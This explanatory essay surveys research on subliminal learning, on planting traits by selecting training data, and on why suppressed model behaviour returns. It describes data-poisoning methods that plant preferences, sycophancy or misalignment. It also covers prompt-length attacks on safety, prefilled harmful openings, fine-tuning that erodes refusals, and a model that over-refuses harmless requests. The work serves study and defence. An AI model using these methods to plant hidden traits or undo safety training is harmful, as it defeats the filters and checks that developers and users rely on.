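Filtering would be easier if an unwanted trait always showed in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that it need not, and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
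2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A program discards every answer containing anything but numbers and separators. In the original experiments this removed 23% to 38% of them.
4. The developer fine-tunes a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. The student answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues got this effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals with Qwen2.5-7B. They also passed traits through code and reasoning traces, and some students picked up misaligned behaviour.

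Nief and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the training set-up. Before this training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students trained on numbers written by a wolf-loving teacher did so 21% of the time with a LoRA rank of 8, 50% with a rank of 32 and 10% with a rank of 512. Full fine-tuning had no effect. The preference also mostly vanished when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. At rank 32, removing the prompt cut the rate from 50% to 13%.

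Numbers could carry a preference through small differences in how often each one appears. Suppose the teacher writes 087 in 1% of positions normally and in 1.1% when it loves owls. A reader could learn almost nothing from one number. But 10,000 answers of ten numbers each contain 100,000 numbers, and together they would typically multiply the odds that the teacher loves owls by about 130. A person checking the lists one by one would see no sign of the preference.

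Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal lies in such frequencies. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept the frequency of each number but removed any pattern in their order. The results varied between models, which apparently carry the trait in different ways. In the small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, compared with only 5% to 36% in Olmo models. Earlier experiments on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

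### How much the shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model or at least behaved very similarly. Their theory explains why sharing a base model helps. If a teacher and a student start from the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights roughly in the teacher's direction. Training the student on the teacher's numbers therefore also passes on the preference for owls.

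Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base model strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model. Chance would rarely put more than 6% of students in this group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
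|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Olmo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Olmo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one Olmo | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of the effects between different models are small, and in Pythia the strongest ones often came after long training that also damaged the student's writing. Transfer also occurred with full fine-tuning, so it does not require LoRA, although low-rank updates may make it easier to produce.

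Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The student wrote the training text itself, and the teacher only supplied the probabilities. A preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can also transfer positive feelings about New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between model families.

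A hidden trait tends to fade over repeated rounds of training when nothing selects for it. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then used it as the first teacher in a chain of ten generations, each a fresh copy of the original model trained on numbers its predecessor generated. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%, so each later generation kept about 90% of the previous rate on average. The researchers chose two of their three chains because the teachers' output passed the filter well, so other chains might lose the trait sooner. They also cite work by Roe and colleagues, in which most of the seven traits studied faded or held steady over repeated rounds. In the rare runs where a trait grew, the writing got worse.

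### Logit-linear selection

In subliminal learning, a biased teacher writes the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that choosing among existing examples can be enough. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt s that describes the behaviour to plant. For a prompt p with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻, the score is

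Δ = [ log P(r⁺|p,s) − log P(r⁻|p,s) ] − [ log P(r⁺|p) − log P(r⁻|p) ]

Suppose a model normally gives the preferred answer four times the probability of the rejected one, and 4.4 times when s describes the model as loving owls. The score is log(4.4/4), or about 0.1. The pair may have nothing to do with owls, but s still makes the model favor the preferred answer slightly more.

The theory behind the method treats a system prompt as a vector φ(s) and a prompt with its answer as another vector ψ(p,r), each with around 10,000 numbers, such that

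log P(r|p,s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p,r)

Adding the system prompt then moves the model in a fixed direction, φ(s) − φ(no prompt). Training on one pair that leans slightly in that direction has little effect, but the effects of thousands of such pairs add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues recommend preference data because the examples in supervised datasets tend to be less varied and already point towards some other behaviour.

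In the experiments Shetty describes in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, an Olmo 2 model with seven billion weights scored examples from Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. The researchers kept the top tenth after removing examples directly related to the target, then fine-tuned student models without the system prompt. A student trained on data selected with elephants in mind warned about "the elephant in the bushes" when giving budgeting advice. Another, whose data was selected with an evil ruler in mind, recommended punishing dissent harshly. Others answered in a foreign language even though all their selected examples were in English.

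The selected data also worked on models with different architectures. The theory predicts this under the researchers' assumption that different models represent prompts and answers in similar ways. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) also found transfer between models, using subsets of the same dataset chosen to produce sycophancy or misalignment.

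Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, interpret such experiments as amplifying tendencies latent in the model. The language result supports this interpretation, since examples in English can make a model use Spanish by default only if it already knows Spanish.

Selection like this could also happen by accident, because developers routinely keep the examples that an AI judge prefers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student saw none of the judge's writing, yet its preference moved towards that animal in 17 of the 48 set-ups.

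### What filtering and tracing can catch

Filters are good at removing explicit mentions of a trait, badly formatted answers and errors that a program can check, but they can't remove a slight leaning spread over thousands of harmless examples. Tang and colleagues went further and excluded the names of ten animals from the teacher's probabilities during training. Transfer fell sharply, but it didn't disappear when teacher and student shared a base model, perhaps because some related words remained.

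Testing the teacher for a trait is useful, but it may not show how much of the trait a student will pick up. In the same study, teachers learned a preference from synthetic documents that stated it either at the start or at the end. The two groups were about equally biased, but teachers whose documents stated the preference at the start passed on much less of it. Testing the student only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss other changes, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits often increase too.

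A better approach is to examine the dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues reasoned that if a system prompt produced the data, that prompt should also predict the data best. Their method, SALVE, first finds 128 vectors that make the data as probable as possible when used in place of a system prompt. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. On number lists from teacher models that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The method also recovered traits planted by logit-linear selection.

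SALVE's mathematical guarantee assumes unlimited, unfiltered data from a prompted teacher, and real datasets rarely meet those conditions. SALVE also found traits in data that had no effect on the student, so a positive result justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that a model has changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from the student's LoRA update, so it can be used when the training data is unavailable.

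These methods can identify a trait without showing which model introduced it. A watermark, a deliberate statistical pattern in a model's output, can help trace the trait to its source. Vo and colleagues cite work in which a watermark persisted in a student model, though only a test designed for it could detect it. For text without a watermark, developers need their own records of which models wrote and filtered each example.

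Checking the final model's behaviour can also miss an inherited trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. Yet on every test prompt, the students' activations were still shifted in the same direction as those of the owl-loving teachers. Adding one student's shift to the original model made it talk about owls, even without the system prompt.

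## Why suppressed behaviour comes back

A model can stop showing a behaviour in its answers and still be able to produce it, as with the students that never mentioned owls but whose activations still leaned towards them. This can always happen with exponential tilting, because it makes unwanted answers rarer but not impossible.

An unusual prompt can make a suppressed behaviour more likely again. So can a cue that a different sort of character is speaking, because the directions for traits such as evil survive post-training. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can have the same effect.

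### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions some prompt will always bring a suppressed behaviour back. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, such as the text that the worst sources in the corpus would produce, and P₊ is everything else. The weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. Post-training makes α small but not zero.

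The theorem assumes that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and that P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. The components must also stay distinguishable. In text sampled from P₋, the log probability of each new sentence must be higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than some amount d on average, however long the text already is.

The proof then takes three steps:

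1. Log ratios add up, so texts of k sentences written by P₋ have an average total above d·k. At least one text s must therefore be more than e^(dk) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊.
2. If s is the prompt, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of P₋ by that ratio. With enough sentences, P₋ dominates however small α was.
3. The model's average score then differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 · (1 − α)/α · P₊(s)/P₋(s), which a longer prompt can make smaller than any chosen ε.

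A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε:

( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) / d

Even drastic suppression adds little to this length, because α appears inside a logarithm. With d at 2 and ε at 0.1, lowering α from 8% to one in a million raises the sufficient length from four sentences to nine.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training also increases d, by making bad behaviour stand out more from the model's usual behaviour. They compared a Llama 2 chat model with its base model, using a version fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋, and estimated that d was five times as high for the chat model. If d rose from 2 to 10 in the example, two sentences would be enough even with α at one in a million, which is fewer than before post-training. In the same experiments, the chat model's behaviour changed after about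 three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, but the behaviours tested were attitudes such as disagreeableness, not dangerous assistance.

Some common safeguards only lengthen the prompt a hostile user needs to bring suppressed behaviour back. Choosing the best of n answers adds log(n)/d sentences, or 2.3 for 100 answers when d is 2. A fixed instruction to behave well adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the user has to supply more text because the model's polite replies count as evidence for P₊, as they did in the argument about the Waluigi effect.

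### Which assumptions real systems may break

Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so describing a model as a mixture of the two requires few assumptions. The assumption that the worse part, P₋, stays bad after every prompt is much stronger. It may fail if developers train the model to recover from a bad start, because text that used to lead to more bad behaviour may then lead to a refusal.

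The difference between the components may also shrink as the text gets longer. The theorem can be extended to cases where it shrinks slowly, but the required prompt length then follows a different formula. Real models accept only a limited amount of text, which could rule out some prompts, but this limit doesn't guarantee safety. The formula gives a sufficient length, and shorter prompts may also work.

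The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists, but it does not give a user access to P₋ to find it. It also covers only the model's output. A product can check requests and answers separately, and withhold an answer the model has already written.

### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues looked at where in an answer safety training takes effect. They gave chat models and their base models the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between each pair's predictions at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

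The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero by lowering only that of the first token. In the experiments with "Okay", reinforcement learning on mathematics similarly changed how the models began far more than how they continued.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. These openings accounted for much of the model's safety. Supplying a refusal opening to the Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the opening's wording.

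Ordinary post-training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once a harmful answer has begun. People who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that refuses from the first word almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues tested adding such unnatural examples as a remedy. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers and trained the chat model to refuse, half the time immediately and half after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to keep its other behaviour the same. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers under different kinds of pressure.

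| Test | Original chat model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer had gone wrong for 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Answer had gone wrong for 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automated search for adversarial prompts | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model became much better at recovering, with only a small loss in the general quality of its answers. But the automated search still succeeded almost one time in five, and deliberately harmful fine-tuning could still undo the training.

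### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

In the same study, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it instead to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on mathematics problems raised it to 3.3%. The rate for a Gemma chat model hardly changed on any of the three tasks, so the risk depends on the model as well as the data.

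Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by restricting how far the first five tokens' probabilities could move. Their method multiplies the usual update for each token by

w = 2 / ( 1 + (q/p)^c )

where p is the token's probability before fine-tuning, q is its current probability and c sets the strictness. If a token's probability has doubled, its next update shrinks to 40% of the usual size when c is 2, but only to 97% when c is 0.1. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The harmful rate after training on summaries was then 3.2%, with almost no loss in the quality of the summaries. This protection is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but it can't bind someone who has the weights and controls the training.

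Adding safety examples to the new data also works. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples kept it at about 2%. Without those examples, the models with early reflections refused less often, like the others, but kept their lead on moral dilemmas. They also kept it when the researchers disabled the internal direction associated with refusal. This suggests that a model's values can be more robust than its refusals.

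### The compression argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason why models drift back. They call it elasticity, meaning that models resist leaving the pretraining distribution and return to it quickly when later training disturbs them.

Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. A program can use a language model to store a text in about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model assigns to the text, so a lower training loss means a smaller file. They consider one model that has to compress the pretraining data, a much smaller alignment dataset and a very small new dataset. Their theorem is that if the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, the new data worsen the compression of the alignment data roughly k times as fast as that of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined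 end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

This result depends on the sizes of the datasets and on some text being able to belong to more than one of them. Without that overlap, the new data would dilute both of the others in the same proportion. The proof also needs an assumption about how probability is spread within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. The theorem describes one model fitted to all the data together, whereas developers train on the datasets in sequence.

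The experiments provide more direct evidence. To test for resistance, the researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the comparison does not measure resistance alone.

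To test for rebound, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster at first and then more slowly. An experiment with positive and negative film reviews gave a similar result.

Rebound was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. The initial decline became steeper as Qwen models grew from 0.5 billion to 4 billion and then 7 billion weights, and as TinyLlama's pretraining grew from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. These ranges are too narrow to show how strong the effect is in today's largest models. A model that starts out safer can also decline further, and unsafe examples would push it towards unsafe answers even without a pull from pretraining.

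### Traces of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) later addressed part of that last problem in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They made models safer, then trained them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Safety still declined, and faster when the safety data had been narrow. The narrowest set used one template for its refusals, while the most varied used many styles.

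Their theory explains why variety should help. In its simplest form, the pull away from safe answers is

−s · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σ bᵢ²

where s is the probability of a safe answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of each possible next token among safe and unsafe answers. Suppose s is 95% and the unsafe answers are spread evenly over 20 tokens. If every refusal starts with the same token, the pull is −0.95. If refusals are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is −0.09. The researchers could not measure these forces in a full-sized model, so the experiments test only whether behaviour moves as the theory predicts.

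Models can also return to bad behaviour after it has been corrected. Huang and colleagues found that models made broadly misaligned by narrow fine-tuning recovered quickly when trained on harmless data. But in a second round of bad training, models whose first round had been longer became misaligned again faster, even when their behaviour had been matched beforehand. The same happened with safety training and with film reviews. A few corrective updates can therefore repair a model's answers without erasing what it learned earlier.

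Behavioural tests alone may miss such differences. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models that saw good and bad examples in different orders during pretraining. After fine-tuning on good examples, all the models behaved well when writing freely, but they differed clearly on prompts designed to draw out bad completions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests looking at individual training examples instead. According to the paper, the examples that differ most from the aligned model's predictions do most to return it to its earlier behaviour.

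A return to pretraining behaviour can be welcome if that behaviour was good. Tice and colleagues report that the tendencies their models learned from documents about AI persisted through further harmless training.

### Making suppression deeper

Suppression can still work in practice, because developers only need a behaviour to stay rare under the conditions a system will meet, not to be impossible under every prompt.

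Newer training methods extend suppression further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preference pairs in stages and suppresses unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression rises from 3.3 to 9.0. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. Training then affects the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision, but the effect fades afterwards, so a wrong decision could still be hard to reverse.

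A model may already be able to recognise harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer, and most clearly at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. A program can insert these tokens partway through an answer to check whether it has become harmful.

Depth has drawbacks, however. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety, and a form of preference training on three base models. On Gemma-2-9B, preference training cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 59% to 3%, while fine-tuning with reasoning cut it to 39%. But the preference-trained model refused 32% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 0.8% for the model trained with reasoning. The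 preference training also used different examples, which may explain part of the gap. No method simultaneously spread refusal across many components of the network, preserved general ability and left the behaviour easy to correct.

Other safeguards can catch what training misses. *SafeThinker* (2026) places a gateway in front of the model that refuses high-risk requests and sends the rest to two answering methods with different protections. If a gateway misses 5% of harmful requests and the model mishandles 4% of those it receives, 0.2% get through, assuming the two fail independently. If the model instead mishandles half of the harmful requests the gateway misses, 2.5% get through.

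### Suppressing behaviour or removing the data

Removing data can prevent some failures that suppression can't. A prompt may bring out a malicious character, but that character can't provide a laboratory result the model never learned. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data also resisted fine-tuning far better than models with post-training safeguards, though a prompt could still supply the missing information.

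Removing data is less effective against general tendencies. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices much more by adding good examples than by removing data. Ji and colleagues think cleaning the pretraining data would make models easier to align, but they do not consider it cost-effective.

For the question about cleaners, filtering would also remove most of the good answers, so the developer would do better to train the model to recover after a bad start, use varied refusals, and test it again after every later round of fine-tuning. Filtering before pretraining is easier to justify for a rare and dangerous laboratory method that ordinary users don't need.
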